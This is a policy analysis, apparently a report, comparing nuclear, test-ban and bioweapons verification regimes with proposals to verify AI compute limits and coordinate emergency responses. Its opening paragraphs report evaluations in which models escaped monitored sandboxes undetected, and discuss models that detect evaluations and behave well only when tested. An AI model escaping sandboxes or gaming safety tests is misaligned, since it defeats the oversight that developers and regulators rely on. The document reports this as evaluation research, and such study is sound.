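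AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The researchers used a version of Mythos without its safeguards and left out the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused, so the result measures how well models can escape when told to, not how often they try to in practice.

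If a fixed test depends on reading a model's reasoning, a pass will be weaker evidence of safety with each generation of models. And if a model behaves well because it recognises the test, every government that accepts the result will make the same mistake, as aviation regulators did with the 737 MAX. Publishing more information may not help. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not solve the problem once the model can detect an evaluation. Rost's wider comparison covers only six cases and relies on one person's ratings, but the argument about detection is consistent with AISI's results.

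Testers can respond by varying the tasks and keeping some of them secret. In July 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secret tasks are harder for outsiders to check, so several institutes with their own secret collections would be better than one institute whose mistakes nobody else could find. Their results would remain comparable if they scored answers the same way and reported how they set up the test.

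AI safety tests also need to change faster than aviation standards. A new ICAO standard typically takes about two years to come into effect, which is tolerable because the physics of flight does not change. When the Network's members used three benchmarks in 2024, they thought two were probably already too easy to separate the best models. A standard-setter for AI could reasonably set the scoring rules and the minimum level of safety, but it should leave the test questions to testers who can replace them within weeks, and let any government stop accepting a test it no longer trusts.

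## Did arms control verification need a single inspectorate?

A safety test covers only the models that a developer hands over. If governments agree to limit what anyone may build, they also need to detect whether anyone is building more than they declared or building in secret. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for more than sixty years, and some proposals for AI copy their main institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear field for lessons about AI. But states have also checked each other's promises about weapons in other ways, some without a central body.

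### How inspectors find missing plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check its peaceful nuclear material. These checks, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit:

1. The state tells the IAEA how each plant works, what nuclear material it holds, and what arrives and leaves.
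2. About once a year the operator measures everything in the plant, and inspectors compare the result with the books.
3. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras record what moves, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.
4. Inspectors visit, sometimes at short notice, to count items, measure a random selection and take samples.
5. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can find single particles of uranium on a cloth and measure their enrichment, which may reveal work that the state did not declare.

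The annual comparison is a simple sum:

Missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg should end it with 110 kg. If inspectors find only 102 kg, 8 kg is missing. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls this a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

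| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb components from it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These amounts are a shared definition of how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect, and the times help inspectors decide how often to look. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, corrects the common mistake of calling these amounts the minimum needed for a bomb.

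Suppose a state takes 2 kg of plutonium from each of four plants, and a different inspectorate checks each plant. If the typical measurement error at a plant is 1 kg, and each inspectorate raises the alarm only when the gap between recorded and measured plutonium is three times that, all four will accept a gap of 2 kg. The state now has 8 kg. Somebody who adds up the four accounts will notice, because random errors partly cancel. The typical error of the total is only 2 kg (√4 × 1), so a gap of 8 kg is four times as large.

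A state can also fool separate inspectors by "borrowing". Say two plants should each hold 20 kg, and someone has removed 8 kg from one of them. A lorry brings 8 kg from the second plant before inspectors visit the first, then returns it before the second is inspected. Each inspector counts 20 kg, although the two plants hold only 32 kg between them. International shipments cause a similar problem, since only someone with both countries' reports can see whether everything that left one country reached the other.

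Several inspectorates could catch all of these tricks if they pooled their accounts in a shared ledger and scheduled some inspections for the same day. Each could still keep its own staff.

Even careful accounting can miss diverted nuclear material. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and a 1 per cent error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. Accounting also cannot detect the loss of material that was never declared. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but they learned only after the Gulf War of 1991 that Iraq had been working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for additional agreements that give it more information and wider access, so that it can check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

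Inspectors also need outside help. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite photographs then showed two sites where it might have hidden the waste. The IAEA also relies on laboratories in several countries to analyze environmental samples, without telling them where the samples come from.

States have arranged verification in at least four ways:

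| Arrangement | Who keeps the record | Who judges | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA, partly from regional bodies' accounts | The IAEA | The IAEA, in some regions with a partner |
| New START | Each side, from data they exchange | Each side | American and Russian teams |
| Nuclear test ban | A data centre in Vienna, and governments | Each government | Nobody until the treaty takes effect |
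| Biological weapons ban | Nobody keeps a verified record | Each government; the UN Security Council can investigate complaints | Nobody |

### The IAEA and its regional partners

Six European states founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957, and its inspectors were already at work when diplomats negotiated the NPT. The members wanted to keep their own inspection system. The Soviet Union objected that this would let Western Europe inspect itself, a fair concern because the members were allies and included West Germany.

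In 1973 the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's seven members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement that kept both inspectorates. Plant operators report to Euratom, which checks their accounts and passes them on to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies the material itself, but is supposed to take Euratom's work into account. In practice, inspectors from both organisations often went to the same plant to check the same records and measure the same material.

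In 1992 the two organisations agreed on a "New Partnership Approach" to reduce this duplication. They would share equipment, laboratories and training, and under the principle of "one job, one person", one inspector would do a task that two had done before. Each organisation still draws its own conclusions. This arrangement is cheaper than the duplication of the 1980s, and safer than the one that failed with the 737 MAX because the IAEA can still take its own measurements. However, if both organisations used the same faulty instrument, they would share its errors.

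Argentina and Brazil had more reason to distrust each other. Both had enriched uranium in secret, and neither had joined the NPT. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Each country has good reason to inspect its rival carefully, but the two could also agree to overlook each other's cheating, and the rest of the world would have no way to tell. Later in 1991 they signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that had the IAEA inspect the plants as well.

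These cases are fairly strong evidence that safeguards do not need a single organisation. When the IAEA plans its checks in a state, it considers how good the national or regional accounting system is, so a competent partner can save it work. Euratom can penalise companies directly, which the IAEA cannot. However, both partnerships contribute to a single set of records, and the IAEA's Board of Governors alone decides whether to report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement.

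The IAEA checks only particular items and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that have joined the NPT, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of the world's weapons material is therefore outside the agency's accounting. Some important definitions also come from outside the IAEA. Two groups of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, list the equipment that their members should sell only under safeguards. The IAEA publishes their lists but belongs to neither group.

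### American and Russian inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union never let an international agency count their missiles. Their agreements of the 1970s relied on "national technical means", mostly satellites, and in 1987 they agreed to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites. New START, the last treaty in this series, took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

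Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged figures on their nuclear forces twice a year and reported changes in between. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, for example, that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. Every missile had a unique identifier, rather like the CVE numbers for software flaws. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, eight at sites that held only missiles and launchers out of service and ten at active bases. At an active base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the number remained visible.

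Ten missiles a year may seem too few. If a share p of the missiles carried extra warheads and inspectors chose k missiles at random, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With ten checks a year, a state that cheated on 20 per cent of its missiles would have an 89 per cent chance of being caught within the year, compared with only about 18 per cent if it cheated on 2 per cent. These figures are approximate because real inspectors had to choose a base before they chose a missile, but they show why a few inspections can deter large-scale cheating and still miss cheating on a small scale.

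The United States and Russia each made all 18 inspections that New START allowed them in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications since the treaty began. All the inspections took place before April 2020, so the two sides together made about 36 a year, the most the treaty allowed.

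New START therefore had a shared ledger without a central bookkeeper, since both governments held the same exchanged data. It had no single decision-maker. A Bilateral Consultative Commission met at least twice a year to discuss problems, but it could not overrule either government. The treaty worked well without one for about nine years, and then fell apart in stages:

| Date | What stopped |
|---|---|
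| April 2020 | Inspections, because of COVID-19 |
| August 2022 | Russia refused to let inspections restart and complained that it lacked equal access |
| November 2022 | Russia called off a meeting of the commission |
| February 2023 | Russia suspended the treaty over Western support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data and notifications |
| March–June 2023 | The United States stopped sending its own data, then its notifications |
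| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expired |

The suspension shows how much inspections had added to what satellites could reveal. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 warheads and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. The State Department could not tell whether it had, partly because national technical means do not provide all the information that inspections and declarations did. It also said that inspections would not have removed all doubt. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes a proposal for each side to count the other's launchers and bombers by satellite, without inspectors. That might work for launchers, but counting the warheads inside a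 missile would be much harder.

Before New START expired, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year, but the United States did not formally respond. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. President Donald Trump wanted a better treaty, preferably one that included China. On 19 November 2026, the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Today's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises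 on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with France and the United Kingdom, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

An international inspectorate might not have saved New START. Russia suspended its participation because of the war in Ukraine, and it could have shut out international inspectors for the same reason. North Korea has expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and Iran has restricted their access. But under an international inspectorate, inspections in one country need not have depended on another country's cooperation. New START relied on reciprocity, so when Russia stopped sending data, the United States did too, and each knew less about the other's nuclear forces. IAEA inspections in Japan continued after North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors.

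### Could only equals have done this?

Bilateral inspection may have worked only because the two sides were so alike. They had similar numbers of long-range weapons, so the same limit suited both and inspections were about equally useful to both. Each side also had satellites to check what the other reported, and could respond if the other cheated.

The history of nuclear diplomacy mostly supports this objection. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and co-authors argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China has similarly long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins them. The US Defense Department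 puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*.

When many states take part, one shared team would also be far less trouble than bilateral inspection. If every state inspects every other, n states need n(n − 1)/2 separate arrangements. Two states need only one, but the nine states with nuclear weapons would need 36. If each of the nine made 18 visits a year to each of the others, every state would receive 144 inspections a year.

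A single inspectorate doesn't remove the problem of unequal power. The IAEA works among very unequal states partly because the NPT exempts the five strongest from most of its checks. A weaker state has more to gain from a shared inspectorate because it may have no satellites of its own, while a stronger state gives up an advantage by joining. Unequal power is therefore a reason not to copy New START for a large group of states, but it doesn't show that those states would accept a central body instead.

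### One network of sensors for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna nevertheless runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations. Different stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, and very low-frequency sound or radioactive particles and gases in the air.

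The stations have to combine their records to locate an explosion. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast and slow waves, and the delay between them shows how far away it was. For events within a few hundred kilometres, a common rule of thumb is:

Distance in kilometres ≈ 8 × delay in seconds

If a seismic station records an event's S waves 50 seconds after its P waves, the event was about 400 km away, somewhere on a circle around the station. A second station usually narrows the location to two places, and a third usually narrows it to one. Three governments that kept their readings secret might each know that something had exploded without knowing in which country.

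North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, when the network was far from complete. More than 20 of its stations recorded the explosion, and about two weeks later one in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that was consistent with the test. The United States had collected radioactive debris sooner, within days, using its own equipment. But the network gave other governments evidence of the test that did not depend on American intelligence.

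The data centre in Vienna sends its data and analysis to member states, and each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. If the treaty took effect, a council of 51 states could send inspectors to a suspected site with at least 30 votes in favour. A single body would therefore decide whether to inspect, but governments would still make the final judgement about the event.

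Governments can share monitoring data and still disagree about whether a nuclear test took place. Arms Control Today reports that the United States has accused China of resuming nuclear tests, and that officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the matter. Smaller explosions are harder for the network to distinguish from small earthquakes or mine blasts. A government with more sensitive secret sensors may then have to choose between revealing them and failing to convince anyone. The test ban is good evidence for running a common network alongside national ones, but weaker evidence that such a network can settle disputes between major powers, because nobody has yet used the treaty's inspections.

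### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. Its members did not begin exchanging annual declarations until 1987. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

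The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while the United States accused it of breaking the treaty. Nobody had the right to inspect the site, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The programme came to light mostly because one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

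The missing inspectorate is only part of the reason for all this, because biology is also much harder to audit than plutonium. Unlike plutonium, bacteria multiply. If they double every half hour and have enough food, one milligram becomes about a kilogram in ten hours (2²⁰ is about a million). No quantity is therefore small enough to ignore, and a yearly total of what went in and out would be of little use. A vaccine factory can also use much of the same equipment to make weapons, and workers can clean it before a visit.

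An inspectorate limited to declared sites would probably have missed Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. The IAEA had the same limitation and missed Iraq's nuclear programme, even though nuclear material is easier to count than biological agents.

Inspectors with more power did better in Iraq after the Gulf War. The United Nations sent a special commission that could search almost anywhere. It could not count bacteria, so it tracked the growth medium used to culture them. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of medium in 1988, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. This suggests that counting materials can help detect a biological weapons programme if inspectors choose the right material. But Iraq accepted these searches after losing a war and while under sanctions,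 and the Soviet Union would hardly have accepted them in 1972.

Russia agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain in 1992, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, largely because of disputes over access to military sites. Separate talks on a permanent inspectorate failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets. By then the chemical weapons treaty had its own inspectors, who later also ruled on the use of such weapons.

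Technical difficulties do not explain the 13 years of uncertainty about Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had thought the Soviet account plausible, led a team there in 1992 and 1993. The team mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, which fitted a leak into the air but not bad meat. The team needed mainly interviews, addresses and old weather records to draw the map. Investigators with a right of entry could probably have drawn it in 1979, whether they came from a world agency or a few governments. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council.

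## Could several inspectorates verify limits on AI computing power?

The inspectors in Iraq made progress once they found a material worth counting. For AI, most proposals are to count compute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain that the alternatives are worse because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space. Training a frontier model, by contrast, uses thousands of specialised chips for months.

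The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

Operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a data centre has 30,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, but achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Together they perform about 10²⁴ operations a day and reach 6 × 10²⁵ in 58 days.

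### What would inspectors check?

Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which companies and governments declare their large collections of chips and what they use them for. Inspectors then have to confirm where the chips are, what they are running and how much compute each training run used. The scheme is only as reliable as its weakest check, because anyone planning to cheat would exploit that one. For example, a perfect count of the chips at every declared data centre does little to verify a limit if there is a large undeclared data centre elsewhere.

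No government yet verifies limits on AI computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU's AI Act and the US reporting rules revoked in January 2025 both relied on developers' own figures. Ansari also rated 20 methods by readiness, using "near-term" for those that still need engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness, April 2026 |
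|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | How many chips each customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
| Inspection of data centres | Which chips are in the building | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Power monitoring | Where large clusters of chips are running | Usable now for rough detection |
| Chip register | Where each advanced chip has gone since it left the factory | Near-term |
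| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip is running | Needs research and development |
| Checkable training records | Whether a model came from the declared training run | Needs research and development |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

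A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. The delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

Distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from that server, and more servers in other places narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

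In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the model. Nvidia already sells chips with some of these features, but according to the work Ansari reviewed, the features did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips at once, as all frontier training does.

A developer can make its training records checkable by saving sealed copies of the partly trained model at intervals. Inspectors then pick one interval, repeat that part of the training on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the result matches the next copy. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype of a simpler system, a training platform that signs a record of the data, settings and finished model so that an outsider can detect later changes.

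Other researchers want to check declared work from outside the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current feeding a single Nvidia H200, whereas a data centre can have tens of thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checking. The design is only schematic, and other methods would be needed to deal with undeclared chips.

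Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that a determined state could evade the technical methods until research made substantial progress. They thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with fairly little preparation. An agreement signed today would therefore have to rely mostly on billing records, visits and information from staff.

### Two certificates and one breach

Suppose governments agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains one model at two sites in different countries, each with 30,000 of the chips described above and its own national inspectorate. After 58 days, each inspectorate has correctly counted 6 × 10²⁵ operations at its site, 40 per cent below the limit, and certifies that the run complied. But the model has used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, 20 per cent above the limit.

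The inspectorates could prevent this without sharing figures if they divided the limit between them. Baker and colleagues suggest halving a threshold when small violations of two kinds could add up to a large one. If each inspectorate allowed only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, both would have raised the alarm. However, an honest developer with a single site could then use only half of what the agreement allows, or a tenth if there were ten inspectorates.

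A shared ledger avoids this cost. But the inspectorates have to agree on a few things for the total to be right.

The inspectorates need a common name for each training run. Developers train models in stages and may use different sites for each, so the ledger should list operations by model rather than by building. Baker and colleagues already treat chips under one controller as a single cluster, even if they are in many places. The inspectorates also have to identify duplicate entries, since a cloud company and its customer may both report the same operations.

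The unit matters just as much. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise. Suppose both sites use 8-bit numbers, and one inspectorate counts each 8-bit operation as half an operation. The ledger then shows 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the same run and no longer shows a breach.

The entries must also arrive in time. Together the two sites pass the limit of 10²⁶ operations on the 49th day. If the inspectorates exchanged figures twice a year, as the United States and Russia did under New START, they would probably learn of the breach after the training had ended. If they exchanged figures monthly, they would see a combined total of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations on day 30 and know that the sites would reach the limit in less than three weeks.

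Nobody keeps such a ledger now. Ansari notes that each cloud provider records only the use of its own service, so no provider's records show the total for a developer that uses two providers, even in the same country.

None of this requires a single organisation to do the inspecting. A better argument for a single inspectorate is that separate ones may be tempted to undercount for companies their own countries depend on, which would make the total too low. But nuclear inspectors dealt with a similar worry about Euratom by letting a second inspectorate take its own measurements. Some companies may accept several sets of inspectors voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from multiple outside organisations, who would monitor measures such as the company's compute allocation.

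Gaps in coverage are a bigger problem than the number of inspectorates. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data that place about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Two inspectorates could therefore cover roughly nine tenths of it, but only if both countries took part. If either stayed out, even perfect records elsewhere would miss some of the most important training runs. Chip registers, like accounts of nuclear material, also need a common record of shipments between countries.

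### Adding up figures without revealing them

A national inspectorate could examine a company's model, data and code within the country and report only the number of operations abroad. A government may not want to tell a rival even how much compute its companies are using, but that number reveals far less than the material inspectors may need to examine to get the count right.

Three inspectorates can add up their counts without showing them to each other. Suppose A has counted 3, B 4 and C 5, in units of 10²⁵ operations. A picks a large secret number, say 1,700, adds its 3 and passes 1,703 to B. B adds 4 and passes 1,707 to C, which adds 5 and returns 1,712 to A. A subtracts the secret number and announces a total of 12, which is above the limit of 10. B and C never learn each other's count or A's, though A and C could work out B's by comparing the number A sent with the number C received.

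The method fails with two inspectorates, because each can subtract its own count from the total to find the other's. They need a device that reveals only whether the total is above the limit. Baker and colleagues describe two technologies that could do this. One is Confidential Computing, hardware that lets several parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project for testing models, but Baker and colleagues think hackers could probably break the current versions. The other is a small cluster of computers that both sides have examined and physically secured, and that outputs only a short answer. With either technology, both sides have to fix the limit in advance, because anyone who could test many different limits would soon find the total.

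These methods protect a count but cannot show that it is accurate. The inspectorates would have to keep the underlying records under seal so that another inspector could check a disputed entry.

### How far can one training run be spread?

The chips that train a model have to keep exchanging results, and connections between countries are much slower than those inside a building. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. If such a model learns from a trillion tokens, its training takes:

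6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

That is less than a thousandth of the limit in the example. The record may have grown since April 2026, and large companies have much faster private connections. Google, for instance, said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Two large, well-connected sites are therefore a more realistic worry for now than thousands of small ones around the world, and large sites are easier for inspectors to find.

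### What a count of operations cannot show

A computation of 10²⁶ operations will be more dangerous in ten years than it is today, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by comparison, will stay about as dangerous as they are now.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. To compare models that had taken different tests, Ho and colleagues placed models and benchmarks on one scale, an approach explained in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A model can get a score on this scale even if it has taken only some of the tests. Researchers can then compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score.

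If the sixfold rate continues, the compute needed after t years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today is:

Compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

This comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The two-year figure is well below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high to catch many frontier models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Even perfect enforcement of the limit would have let most of these models through. backslashN calls this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that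 rely on verifying compute. The count also excludes compute used after training, even though a model can often solve harder problems by reasoning for longer.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

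A limit on loss would also change what inspectorates have to share. Inspectors would measure loss on the model itself after its first stage of training, so they would not have to add up figures from different sites. Any inspectorate could do this if it had access to that version of the model and used the same text as the others. Counting operations does not require access to the model, because the count can come from hardware records.

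### Why some people still favour compute limits

Advocates of compute limits have anticipated that algorithms will improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using broad tests of capability. If a model reaches a given level of capability with less compute than earlier models needed, the panel could adjust the limit accordingly.

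At the sixfold rate, the panel would have to halve the limit about every five months. After about two and a half years, the limit would be 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 of the chips in the example could perform in a month. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months, so the limit would soon fall below what inspectors could reliably check. The lower limit would also cover many more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks objected that a draft US bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover much smaller start-ups.

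Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can hold back a capability indefinitely. They think verification should monitor the frontier, so that governments can understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Better algorithms undermine this aim less than they undermine a fixed limit, because a developer with the same algorithms and more chips can still usually build the stronger model.

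The most dangerous models may still need a lot of compute. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, points out that a statement about "most" Claude models allows for the strongest ones to have used more. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Nesov's figures are guesses, but they are consistent with what Anthropic has disclosed. On this view, a limit of 10²⁶ would still be of some use, though it is loose.

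Limits on large training runs might also reduce the gains from better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help little in small runs and more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Developers who could not do large runs would then miss part of the benefit. Davidson's paper is about whether AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone, and Davidson guesses that this dependence on scale has a small effect on that.

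An international agreement could also use a compute threshold as the EU does, to decide which models need closer assessment rather than to determine which are dangerous. A safe model above the threshold would then face extra tests but not a ban, although a dangerous model below it could still go unnoticed.

If governments keep lowering the threshold, their inspectorates must all switch to each new figure on the same day. Otherwise one may certify a training run against a threshold of 10²⁶ operations while another already applies 5 × 10²⁵, and developers will prefer the country with the higher threshold.

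## Who has to be able to declare and direct an emergency response?

A developer could stay within every agreed limit and still lose control of a model. Somebody would then have to raise the alarm, stop the activity, direct the response and give the all-clear. Different people can do these four jobs. In a hotel fire, any guest can set off the alarm, and the manager can shut off the gas. One fire officer directs the crews, and the guests go back inside only after someone has declared the building safe.

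### How many authorities should have to agree?

Suppose five authorities watch for AI emergencies. Each has a probability of 0.2 of missing a real emergency, and a probability of 0.05 of raising the alarm over a harmless scare. If their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how many of them must agree before anyone acts:

| Authorities that must agree | Real emergencies missed | Harmless scares that cause a false alarm |
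|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.2⁵ = 0.03% | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Any three | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All five | 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% | 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million |

If only one scare in 100 is real, the "any one" rule produces about 22 false alarms for every real emergency. That is tolerable if an alarm only wakes a few officials, but not if it cuts off a country's internet. The less disruptive an action is, and the easier it is to reverse, the fewer authorities should have to agree to it.

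The five authorities' errors may not be independent, because all five may rely on the same developer's account. Suppose half of each authority's errors have a cause that misleads all five. The "any one" rule then misses 10 per cent of real emergencies, about 300 times as many as before. Requiring all five to agree no longer prevents false alarms, which now occur in 2.5 per cent of harmless scares. If all five repeat one source, every rule misses 20 per cent of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless scares, as a single authority would.

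### Declaring a health emergency

The WHO's health regulations, formally the International Health Regulations, separate the alarm from the decision:

1. Each state keeps an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When the state learns of a worrying event, it has 48 hours to assess it against four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.
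2. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.
3. The WHO's Director-General can convene a committee of outside experts, which hears from the affected state and gives advice.
4. The Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern" and issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed.

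The Director-General of the World Health Organization has sole authority only to decide whether an emergency exists. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although his advisory committee had split nine to six against it. States do not have to follow the Director-General's recommendations, so the practical effect of a declaration varies a good deal.

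| Emergency | Timing of the declaration | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak and after more than 900 deaths | The UN set up an emergency mission and the United States announced a military deployment, but only in September |
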